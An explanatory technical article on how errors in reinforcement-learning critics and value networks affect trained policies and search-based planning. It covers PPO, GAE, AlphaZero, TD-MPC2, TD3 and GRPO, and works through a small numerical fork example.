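# Critic errors in actor-critic training and value-network errors in deployment-time planning

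## What are a critic and a value network, and when is each one consulted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error, from numerical rewards. Many such systems also learn to predict how much reward will follow from a given situation. Some engineers use this prediction only during training, as a *critic* that helps shape the system's behaviour, and leave it out of the finished product. Others keep it as a *value network*, which the finished system consults whenever it compares possible futures to choose an action. An error in a critic can affect the finished system's actions only through what the system learned in training, whereas an error in a value network can affect the choice of action directly.

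### States, returns and values

At each step the system observes a *state* (a chess position, say, or the joint angles of a robot), chooses an *action*, and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy*, written $\pi$, maps each state to a choice of action, or more often to probabilities over actions. The *return* is the sum of the present reward and all later ones, in which a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

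$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much weight future rewards get. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets it to 0.997 for DreamerV3, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft. With this value, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 5% of its weight.

A *value function* gives the expected return from a state. But the return depends on what the agent does next, so a value is always relative to some policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on. $V^*(s)$ is the expected return if it follows the best possible policy. (A close relative, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards.)

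$V^\pi$ and $V^*$ can differ greatly. In a chess position that is a forced win, a player following $\pi$ may nearly always miss the long winning line and lose. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $V^*$ is then +1 and $V^\pi$ is close to −1, so an estimate of −0.9 is about right for $V^\pi$ but badly wrong for $V^*$.

*Value error* is the learned estimate minus the true value at a given state, and which true value matters depends on how the estimate is used. A critic needs to estimate $V^\pi$, because training uses it to help judge whether an action turned out better than the current policy usually does. A planner choosing the best available future would be better served by $V^*$. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *TD-M(PC)²* that planning ideally calls for a value near $V^*$, while TD-MPC2, a robot-control agent that plans with a learned value function, learns the value of a separate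 policy that it trains alongside the planner. They measured the error relative to that policy's $V^\pi$ by comparing the estimate with the policy's average discounted return over 100 episodes. The estimate was 15% too high on a simple hopping task and 2,159% too high on a humanoid running task with 61 action dimensions. The error relative to $V^*$ would be different, and it can't be measured by running the policy.

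Researchers sometimes knowingly plan with the value function of the wrong policy because training the right one takes too much computation. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a program for the board game Hex in which a fast neural network imitates a slow tree search, called the expert. They wanted the expert's value function, but training one without severe overfitting takes more than 100,000 independent games, and the expert ran thousands of simulations for every move. They instead trained the value function on games played by the fast network and used it in the expert's search. Even a perfect estimate of the fast network's chances of winning would have differed somewhat from the expert's chances.

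### The critic's route: experience into policy updates

The standard example of an algorithm that consults its critic only during training is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each training cycle, the current policy, or actor, acts in the environment for $T$ steps while the algorithm records the states, actions and rewards. The critic assigns values to the states visited. The algorithm uses the rewards and these values to compute an *advantage* for each action, an estimate of how much better the action did than the policy's average from that state. An optimizer then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and fits the critic to the new data.

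One simple form of the advantage that PPO can use is

$$\hat{A}_t = \Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k\Big) + \gamma^{T-t}\, V(s_T) - V(s_t)$$

The sum covers the recorded rewards from step $t$ on, each discounted for its delay. The critic appears twice. $V(s_t)$ is the baseline, the return the critic predicted before the action. $V(s_T)$ stands in for the rewards that would have come after the recording stopped, which is called *bootstrapping*. An error in either term can change the size of an update, and sometimes its sign.

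If the critic and the actor are separate networks, the critic's training loss does not contribute directly to the actor's gradient, and the critic affects the actor only through the advantage. *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (2026), an application to particle physics, describes its own system this way. Schulman and colleagues also allow the two to share parameters, in which case training the critic also changes layers that the actor uses. The critic is optional, and the older algorithm REINFORCE has none. It multiplies each update by the raw recorded return instead, so its updates are noisier.

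Once training ends, the actor can run alone. *Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies for Real-world Ball-in-a-Cup* (2019) states that the critic "is no longer needed, and can be discarded". In some designs the critic cannot be used after training because it needs inputs that the deployed system lacks. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) gives the critic the full internal state of a simulator and the actor only camera images, and a real robot has no simulator state to read. *EVOL* (2026) recommends sequences of study topics to students. Its critic receives a simulated student's mastery as it changes from step to step, which a real tutoring system cannot observe before the student has practised. The deployed system therefore produces the whole study path with the actor alone.

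### The value network's route: scores at every move

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses its value estimate differently, to help choose each move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe one neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability for each legal move and a number $v$, its estimate of the expected result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). To choose a move, AlphaZero runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations and averages the values found in each branch. It then plays the move that the search visited most. The search uses $v$ to score the position each continuation reaches, unless the game has ended there, in which case it uses the actual result.

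AlphaZero runs this search in both training and match play. In training, it picks moves for both sides with 800 simulations per move. The results of the finished games then become the targets for $v$, and the search's weighting of the moves becomes the target for the move probabilities. A value error therefore affects what the network learns as well as how it plays. In match play, the search uses the value network far more per move than in training. Silver and colleagues report about 80,000 positions per second in chess and matches at one minute per move, which comes to nearly five million positions for a single move.

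Public code has the same structure. OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, the documentation of a small re-implementation in an open-source library of games and algorithms, describes an "evaluator" that scores positions for the tree search. In classical MCTS, the evaluator plays random moves to the end of the game to get a score. The AlphaZero version uses a value network instead, and the same evaluator runs both during training and when someone plays against a saved network.

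### Systems that learn a model of the world

Some agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, but not all of them use it to choose actions. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) distinguish decision-time planning, where the model helps to select an action, from background planning, where it only helps to update a policy.

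Dreamer, like PPO, uses its critic only in training. Its actor and critic learn from imagined 16-step trajectories that the world model generates, and the critic accounts for rewards beyond those steps. Hafner and colleagues state that in the environment, the agent samples its actions from the actor "without lookahead planning". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, classes every version from the first Dreamer to DreamerV4 as background planning. It adds that Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, used model-predictive control, which optimizes a short sequence of actions, executes the beginning of it, and then optimizes again. A learned world model can evidently be used either to train an actor or to plan actions in the environment.

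TD-MPC2 does plan when it acts. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), who tested it on 104 continuous-control tasks in *TD-MPC2*, have it sample many candidate action sequences of length $H$ at each decision step, run them through the world model, and score each one by

$$\hat{r}_t + \gamma \hat{r}_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat{r}_{t+H-1} + \gamma^H \hat{Q}(z_{t+H}, a_{t+H})$$

where $\hat{r}$ is a predicted reward, $z$ is the model's internal representation of the state, and $\hat{Q}$ is a learned value. Without the last term the planner would ignore everything past its short horizon. The agent executes the first action and plans again at the next step, and it gathers its training data in the same way. It also trains an auxiliary policy to choose actions with a high $\hat{Q}$, and that policy proposes some of the candidates. The value estimate thus affects both which futures TD-MPC2 considers and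 how it ranks them. The design is still current: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook treatment, counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control.

| System | What the value estimate does in training | What picks the action at deployment | Is the value estimate in use at deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Enters the advantage behind each policy update | The actor | No |
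| DreamerV3 | Enters the actor's updates, on imagined trajectories | The actor | No |
| AlphaZero | Scores positions in the search that plays the training games and sets the policy's targets | Tree search with the value network | Yes, at every move |
| TD-MPC2 | Trains the auxiliary policy and scores the plans that gather data | A planner that adds a learned value to predicted rewards | Yes, at every decision step |

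### An intervention test

One way to tell the two arrangements apart is to imagine replacing the value estimate with arbitrary numbers after training and leaving everything else unchanged. A deployed PPO or Dreamer agent would behave exactly as before, because it doesn't use the estimate when choosing actions. AlphaZero and TD-MPC2 would generally behave differently, because they use the estimate in the comparison that selects the action.

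If the actor and critic share layers, the test should overwrite only the critic's output, not the shared layers. The new values must also change how states compare with each other. Adding 10 to every terminal value in TD-MPC2, for example, raises the score of every candidate sequence by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The test's result also depends on when the critic is overwritten. Overwriting a PPO critic halfway through training will probably produce a different actor, so the critic's errors may have affected the finished agent even though that agent ignores its critic.

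Errors in a planner's value network can change its move, but many don't. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check the value estimate in every legal position. The program played optimally, yet in some positions its value network predicted a loss when the true result was a win. Most of these were positions it had rarely or never visited in training.

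The test's result also depends on how a network is deployed. Hamrick and colleagues compared versions of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. Some versions acted by search, and others sampled directly from the learned policy. One version used search only to compute the policy's training targets, not to choose actions. Across their environments, it reached a median of 68.5% of full MuZero's performance, on a scale where an untrained policy scores zero. Overwriting this version's value output after training would not change its actions, even though its architecture has everything a planner needs.

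### The fork example

A small decision problem can show how one value error affects both arrangements. An agent at a fork has two actions. Action A leads to state 1, whose true value is 1. Action B leads to state 2, whose true value is 0. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), and the move earns no reward. The agent makes no choices after the fork, so $V^\pi$ and $V^*$ are equal at states 1 and 2.

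| Action | Leads to | True value | Learned estimate | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | State 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | State 2 | 0 | 3 | +3 |

The policy starts at 50/50, so $V^\pi$ at the fork is 0.5, while $V^*$ is 1. The learned estimate is correct for the better state and much too high for the worse one. Lin and colleagues use a similar toy problem, a graph of six states with a wrong value at one of its two end points.

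### Where alignment comes in

The glossary of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines the outer alignment problem as the problem of aligning the objective a system is trained on with what its programmers want, though there are now competing definitions. It defines the inner alignment problem as the problem of aligning the objective a trained system itself pursues with the objective it was trained on.

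In the fork example, the estimate for state 2 is wrong by 3 even if the reward is exactly what the designers intended. It isn't obvious whether such an error adds to outer-alignment risk, or whether it adds more when the deployed system keeps consulting the estimate than when the engineers delete it after training.

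## How does a critic's error reach the trained policy?

In the fork example, the critic values state 2 at 3 when its true value is 0. The effect of this error on the policy depends on where it enters the advantage. An error in the baseline, $V(s_t)$, makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average. An error in the bootstrap value, which stands in for later rewards the algorithm didn't observe, changes the average update and can reverse its direction.

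### A wrong baseline adds noise, not bias

A policy-gradient algorithm moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$ fastest. To find that direction, write $P_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ (a whole run of states and actions) and $R(\tau)$ for its total reward, with $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity. Then

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

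The second step uses $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$. The third step works because $\log P_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of the actions' log-probabilities and environment terms that don't depend on $\theta$. An action can't change the rewards that came before it, so those rewards contribute zero to the gradient on average, and the return from step $t$ onwards, $G_t$, can replace $R(\tau)$.

Now subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from $G_t$. At any given state, the subtracted part has the average

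$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s) = b(s)\sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

because the action probabilities sum to 1 whatever $\theta$ is. Nothing in this argument requires $b$ to be anywhere near $V^\pi$. Two years before PPO appeared, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proved a slightly more general version, in which $b$ may also depend on earlier states and actions, just not on the action it is helping to judge.

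In the fork example, let $\theta$ be the logit of action A, so the policy picks A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and starts at $\theta = 0$. The factor $\nabla \log \pi$ is $1-p = 0.5$ after action A and $-p = -0.5$ after action B. The returns are 1 and 0, so the sampled gradient is $0.5(1-b)$ after A and $0.5b$ after B. Their average is 0.25 for every $b$.

| Baseline $b$ at the fork | Gradient after A | Gradient after B | Average | Standard deviation |
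|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (the true $V^\pi$) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

With $b = 5$, a single trip to the good state makes the agent *less* likely to go there again. It takes 81 trips to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.25, the size of the signal. So with a bad baseline, the agent needs more data, sometimes much more.

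The proof requires the baseline to be independent of the current action, and an implementation can break this condition by accident. Schulman and colleagues compute each batch's advantages before refitting the critic to that batch. If they refitted it first and it fitted the new data perfectly, every gap between prediction and outcome would vanish, and the policy gradient would be zero. A critic can, however, use information that the policy can't see, such as the reference answer to a maths problem, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) do in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. This adds no bias to the baseline as long as the extra information is independent of the current action given the state.

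The result also holds only on average, while training uses finite batches. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, point out that PPO makes several passes over each batch and clips updates that have moved the policy too far. A value error can flip the sign of a sampled advantage, which helps determine whether the clipping applies. Two PPO runs that differ only in their baselines can therefore end with different policies, even though their first gradients agree in expectation.

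### Bootstrapping lets the error change the direction

The shortest advantage estimate looks one step ahead and trusts the critic for the rest:

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The last term is still a harmless baseline, but $V(s_{t+1})$ depends on where the action led, so the proof doesn't cover it. In the fork example, the estimate is $1-b$ for action A and $3-b$ for action B, and the expected gradient on the logit of A becomes $0.25(1-3) = -0.5$. On average, training now favours the worse action. A bigger batch won't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of −0.5. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance because, even with unlimited samples, a biased algorithm can settle on a policy that isn't a local optimum.

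Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method they proposed, interpolates between trusting the critic and waiting for the rewards. Let $\hat{A}_t^{(k)}$ be the advantage estimate that uses $k$ real rewards before it bootstraps. GAE averages these estimates with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each further step:

$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = (1-\lambda)\big(\hat{A}_t^{(1)} + \lambda \hat{A}_t^{(2)} + \lambda^2 \hat{A}_t^{(3)} + \dots\big) = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

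where $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step estimate. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the full recorded return minus the baseline, which adds no bias however wrong the critic is. In between, $\lambda$ introduces bias only where the critic is inaccurate.

To apply this to the fork, suppose the agent collects its reward (1 or 0) on leaving state 1 or state 2. The advantage of A is $1-b$ at any $\lambda$, because the critic is right about state 1. The advantage of B is $3(1-\lambda) - b$. The expected gradient is therefore

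$$0.25\,\big(1 - 3(1-\lambda)\big) = 0.25\,(3\lambda - 2)$$

which has the right sign only if $\lambda$ exceeds 2/3. At the common setting of 0.95 it is 0.21, not far below the true 0.25. The size of the error matters too. If the critic had put state 2 at 0.9, the sign would be right at every $\lambda$, because the two states would still be in the right order.

A $\lambda$ of 0.95 is comfortably high enough here only because the reward comes so soon. If state 2 is replaced by a corridor of $n$ states, each of which the critic values at 3, with the reward of 0 at the far end, real experience has a weight of only $\lambda^n$. The sign is then right only if $\lambda^n > 2/3$, which fails once the corridor has 8 states at $\lambda = 0.95$, or 41 at $\lambda = 0.99$. Both lengths are short compared with a language model's chain of reasoning, which can run to thousands of steps.

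Schulman and colleagues found the best results at intermediate values of $\lambda$, between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and between 0.96 and 0.99 for teaching a simulated biped to run. They describe the bias at $\lambda = 0$ as "prohibitively large". On a third task, getting the biped to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well, so accepting bias from bootstrapping doesn't always improve results.

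### Experience corrects the critic, if the agent has the experience

A critic's error can be temporary. Each time the agent visits state 2, it receives 0, and the critic's estimate moves towards 0. With a critic learning rate of 0.5, the estimate falls from 3 to 1.5 after one visit and to 0.75 after two. It is then below the value of state 1, so even the one-step gradient points in the right direction.

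But the policy has changed in the meantime. The table shows its changes, assuming that the actor takes the expected one-step gradient with a learning rate of 1 and that the agent visits state 2 once between updates.

| Update | Estimate for state 2 | Gradient on the logit of A | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.50 | 38% |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.12 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.06 | 36% |
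| 4 | 0.38 | +0.14 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.19 | +0.19 | 44% |
| 6 | 0.09 | +0.22 | 50% |

The critic ranks the two states correctly from the third update on, but the policy does not return to its starting point until the sixth. If the engineers stop training after the second update and delete the critic, the deployed agent picks the better action 35% of the time and has no way to improve.

When the critic overestimates a state, the agent visits it more often, and those visits expose the error. Underestimates don't attract these corrective visits. Suppose the critic were right about state 2 but valued state 1 at −1. The one-step gradient would be −0.25, so the agent would visit state 1 less and less often, and each lost visit would delay the correction.

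The error also goes uncorrected if the agent can't visit the state. In offline training, the algorithm learns from a fixed log of past behaviour. If nobody in the log ever took action B, more passes over the log won't supply the missing reward of 0, and the estimate stays at 3 unless the network happens to generalize well from other states. The error can also spread, because a critic that learns by bootstrapping uses its estimate for state 2 in its targets for any earlier state from which the current policy would go there.

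Critic errors can also persist in online training, though on a smaller scale. If the policy reaches a state only once in a million steps, the critic's estimate for that state gets few corrections. Errors in that estimate matter little during training because the state is so rare, but they may matter a great deal if the deployed system reaches it often.

### Actors that climb the critic

In PPO, some real reward usually enters the advantage. Another family of algorithms takes the actor's update from the critic alone. *Actor-Critic Methods*, a textbook chapter, derives the basic version, the deterministic policy gradient. The policy $\pi_\theta(s)$ outputs a single continuous action, such as a set of joint torques, and the critic learns $Q(s,a)$. The actor's gradient is

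$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\Big]$$

The second factor is the gradient of the learned value with respect to the action. The actor changes its action in the direction that raises the critic's value estimate, and rewards affect the actor only through what the critic has learned from them.

Part of the baseline result still holds. An error that is the same for all actions in a state has no effect, because it doesn't change the slope. Errors that vary between actions can matter even when they are tiny. Adding $0.01\sin(1000a)$ to a perfect $Q$ changes no value by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by as much as 10.

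Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains neural networks in this way. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are later refinements, and SAC uses a randomized policy with a bonus for staying random. All three train the actor to favor actions the critic overrates. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate of each is off by +1 or −1 at random. The critic's average error is zero, but an actor that picks the highest estimate will almost certainly choose an action overrated by 1. Training the critic then compounds the error, because its target, $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi_\theta(s'))$, includes the critic's estimate for the action the actor chose because that estimate was high.

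TD3's main remedy is to train two critics and use the lower of their estimates in the target. The actor is trained to maximize only the first critic's estimate. In the ten-action example, the first critic's estimate for the action the actor finds is 1 too high, but the second critic's is as likely to be 1 too low as 1 too high. The lower estimate therefore has an error of +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the average error in the target drops from about +1 to about 0. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, to give the critics time to settle, and adds a little noise to the action in the target, which smooths out narrow peaks like those of the ripple.

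Taking the lower of two estimates gives a value that is too low on average (by 0.5 here) for an action that the actor did *not* pick for its high score. Underestimating is probably safer than overestimating, since the actor tends not to choose underrated actions. A bigger problem is that the two critics learn from the same data, so both can overestimate the same action, and then the lower estimate is still too high.

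Language models can also exploit a critic. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) starts from an ordinary PPO run on maths problems, freezes the critic, calibrates its scores, and continues training the policy with those scores as the only reward. The critic's score has a bias related to response length. When trained on the continuous score, the policy first outperformed normal PPO, which still had access to the correct answers, but then lost that gain. Correcting for length and reducing the score to pass or fail prevented it from exploiting the bias, and the policy then matched normal PPO on responses of up to 5,120 tokens. This is an extreme case, because the critic in normal PPO keeps receiving real outcomes, which would eventually expose such a bias.

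If the actor and critic share layers, a wrong value target can also change the policy's behaviour directly, without going through the advantage, and the baseline proof doesn't cover this. Engineers accept the risk because sharing saves time. *Actor-Critic Methods* notes that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, used one network for both jobs, which made both evaluating positions and learning features faster.

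### How accurate are the critics of language models?

When engineers train a language model with PPO, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). On maths problems, the reward usually comes once, at the end, for a correct answer. The true value of a half-finished solution is therefore the probability that the model will get it right from there. Researchers can measure this by having the model finish the same solution many times and counting the successes, which makes language models unusually good for checking a critic.

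*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this with 256 completions per step for a model with 7 billion parameters. The critic had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which by the usual standard means it was well trained. Yet for most of the training run, when given five possible next steps sampled from the same point, it rated the best one highest about as often as random guessing would. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps look like the training data and later ones vary more.

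A critic can explain most of the variance and still be unable to rank five next steps, probably because it can tell an easy problem from a hard one, or a promising attempt from a hopeless one, without following what happens within an attempt. Li and colleagues found this pattern two years later when they estimated true values at 20 points in each of 64 responses. The true values jumped sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. As PPO training went on, the critic got better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. *TPPO* (2026) shows cases in which the critic's value rises where the true value falls, or the reverse.

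Li and colleagues trace part of the flatness to the way the critic learns. Every token in a response gets the same target, the final result $R$. The loss for a response is the average squared gap between the critic's predictions and $R$. If $\bar v$ is the mean of those predictions and $\operatorname{Var}(v)$ is their variance within the response, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v)$$

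The second part penalizes any variation within the response. This penalty matters when data are limited, but it can't be the whole explanation, since with unlimited data and a flexible enough network the same loss is minimized at the true values. The other proposed cause is that neighbouring tokens have almost identical contexts, so training on all of them mostly repeats the same update.

The fix is to train the critic at only three or four well-spaced points per response, with nothing else changed. Here $\lambda = 1$, so the critic is only a baseline, yet the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on seven maths tests still rose from 37.6% to 45.6%. If a better baseline can't change the average gradient, the gain has to come from less noise, from the way PPO clips and reuses its batches, or from both. Training the critic at three randomly placed points didn't help (36.6%).

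### From a biased critic to short answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trace a critic's error through to the policy's behaviour. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.) When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model with standard PPO, its responses became much shorter and its scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) fell. The rewards depended only on the final answer, so they did not favour short responses.

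They traced the cause to initializing the critic from a reward model, which was common practice. A reward model is trained to score *complete* responses, and it gives lower scores to text that is less finished. Used as a value function, it therefore rises steadily along the response. Each $\delta_t$ contains the difference $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is then positive at nearly every token regardless of merit. GAE adds these differences up, so early tokens get the most undeserved credit. Training then shifted the model towards the tokens that come early in a response, and it stopped writing long chains of thought.

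The second problem was that the critic's own training targets used $\lambda = 0.95$. This gave a reward at the end of the response a weight of 0.6% a hundred tokens earlier and practically none a thousand tokens earlier, which was too little for the critic to learn from.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on responses from the fixed starting policy until it predicted their returns well. They also computed the critic's targets with $\lambda = 1$ while keeping a lower $\lambda$ for the actor. With both changes, the AIME score rose from 5.6% to 41.9%. Pretraining the critic was enough to stop the answers from collapsing, which is good evidence that the critic's initial bias had caused the collapse.

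Their further claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient is right for the baseline but wrong for the bootstrapped terms, which remain in their formula whenever the actor's $\lambda$ is below 1. In the fork example at $\lambda = 0.5$, the arbitrary value 3 gives a gradient of −0.125. Their results don't depend on this claim. With the improved critic, AIME scores were 34.3% at an actor $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1, so a little bootstrapping from a reasonably good critic gave better scores than none.

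A fixed $\lambda$ still puts less weight on the real outcome as responses get longer. VAPO, a later method that Wei and colleagues adopt in their experiments, ties it to the length $H$ of the response:

$$\lambda(H) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

As responses get longer, the weight on the real outcome at the first token then approaches a constant, $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is about 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$. Both are below the 0.67 required in the long corridor of the fork example, but an error that large along an entire response is presumably rare.

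### Training without a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) leaves the critic out. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. All tokens in a response share this one number. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by $\sigma_r$.

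In the fork example, GRPO would send the agent down the fork several times and compare the rewards it received. It doesn't estimate the value of state 2, so the error of 3 can't arise. The group mean isn't quite a valid baseline, because it includes the reward of the action being judged. In Dr. GRPO, though, the only effect is to multiply the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$ for a group of size $G$. With 16 trips, the gradient is 0.234 instead of 0.25 and still points in the right direction. The drawback is that GRPO has no way to tell the good steps in a response from the bad ones.

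After DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO in 2025, most open-source projects dropped their critics, so training a strong reasoning model evidently does not require an accurate critic. Whether a critic helps seems to depend on how good it is. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the two groups that compared an ordinary critic, no critic and an improved critic.

| Test | PPO, ordinary critic | GRPO, no critic | PPO, improved critic |
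|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues: AIME, 32B model | 5.6 | 35.8 | 41.9 |
| Li and colleagues: seven maths tests, 4B model | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Li and colleagues: seven maths tests, 8B model | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |

Kazemnejad and colleagues found a similar advantage for accurate values. They replaced the critic with averages over nine fresh completions from each step and kept every other setting the same. This method beat PPO and GRPO. Each update took up to five times as long, but the method reached PPO's best score in less total time.

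All three groups were proposing a better way to estimate values, however, and each compared methods under more or less one training setup. Wei and colleagues had no such method to promote and varied the conditions across more than 1,200 training runs. They describe a gradient estimate by two numbers: $c$, the cosine of the angle between its average and the true gradient, and $\nu$, the amount of noise relative to that average. With $B$ trajectories per update, the expected cosine is roughly

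$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch shrinks the noise term but can't raise the result above $c$. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers both $\nu$ and $c$, so it should help with small batches and hurt with large ones. In the fork example, one-step bootstrapping gives a $c$ of −1, so more data makes the update more reliably wrong. An experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, tested this using a nearly exact gradient computed from about two million trajectories. Every version of PPO had a lower $c$ than GRPO, and PPO had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons.

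The training results mostly follow the prediction. On maths problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses per update, but with 1,024 or more, GRPO led or tied. For agents doing long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO was up to 5.9 points ahead at 128 and 512 trajectories and level at 2,048, though each setting had only one training run. PPO with heavy bootstrapping lost its lead at large batch sizes in every setting where Wei and colleagues tried it. With light bootstrapping it usually still tied, and on the longest HalfCheetah task it was still ahead at 65,536 trajectories per update. Wei and colleagues also pretrained the language-model critics and gave them reference answers or the hidden tests, which is help that most critics don't get.

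Critic accuracy matters most when generating trajectories takes a lot of compute or the algorithm relies heavily on bootstrapping. In the terminal tasks, PPO needed about 91 GPU-hours to match what GRPO achieved in 342. With enough trajectories per update, GRPO matched PPO in most settings, and the critic then added overhead without improving results.

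## How does a value-network error change a move chosen by search?

Unlike a critic, a value network is still used after training, so any remaining error can affect the choice of move whenever a relevant position comes up. The error often leaves the choice unchanged, because the search combines many estimates and sometimes reaches the real outcome. But the search also concentrates on positions that score well, including those the network overrates.

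### One AlphaZero decision, step by step

For each move $a$ from a position $s$ in its tree, AlphaZero stores three numbers. $N(s,a)$ is how many simulations have tried the move, $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of those simulations, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network's policy output gives the move. A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$. Grupen and colleagues give the second term as

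$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is higher for moves that have scored well so far. $U$ is higher for moves that the policy output rates highly, and it shrinks each time the search visits the move. $c$ sets the balance between the two. In MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, $c$ starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of simulations (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

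When the simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the program adds it. The network then produces move probabilities and a value $v$ for the new position, and each of its moves starts with $N = 0$ and $Q = 0$. Next, the program carries $v$ back along the path and updates every move on the way:

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N Q + v}{N + 1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N + 1$$

In a two-player game the sign of $v$ flips at each level, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

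After the last simulation in a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In training, it picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count. Neither rule uses $Q$ directly, so a value error changes the move only by changing the visit counts.

AlphaZero scores finished games by the rules, so a value-network error can't change the score of a checkmate that the search has reached. MuZero has no access to the rules inside its search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that it always uses the network's value, and that a simulation can continue past the end of the game. Training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result there but doesn't guarantee this, so an error at a finished position can enter the value averages in MuZero's search.

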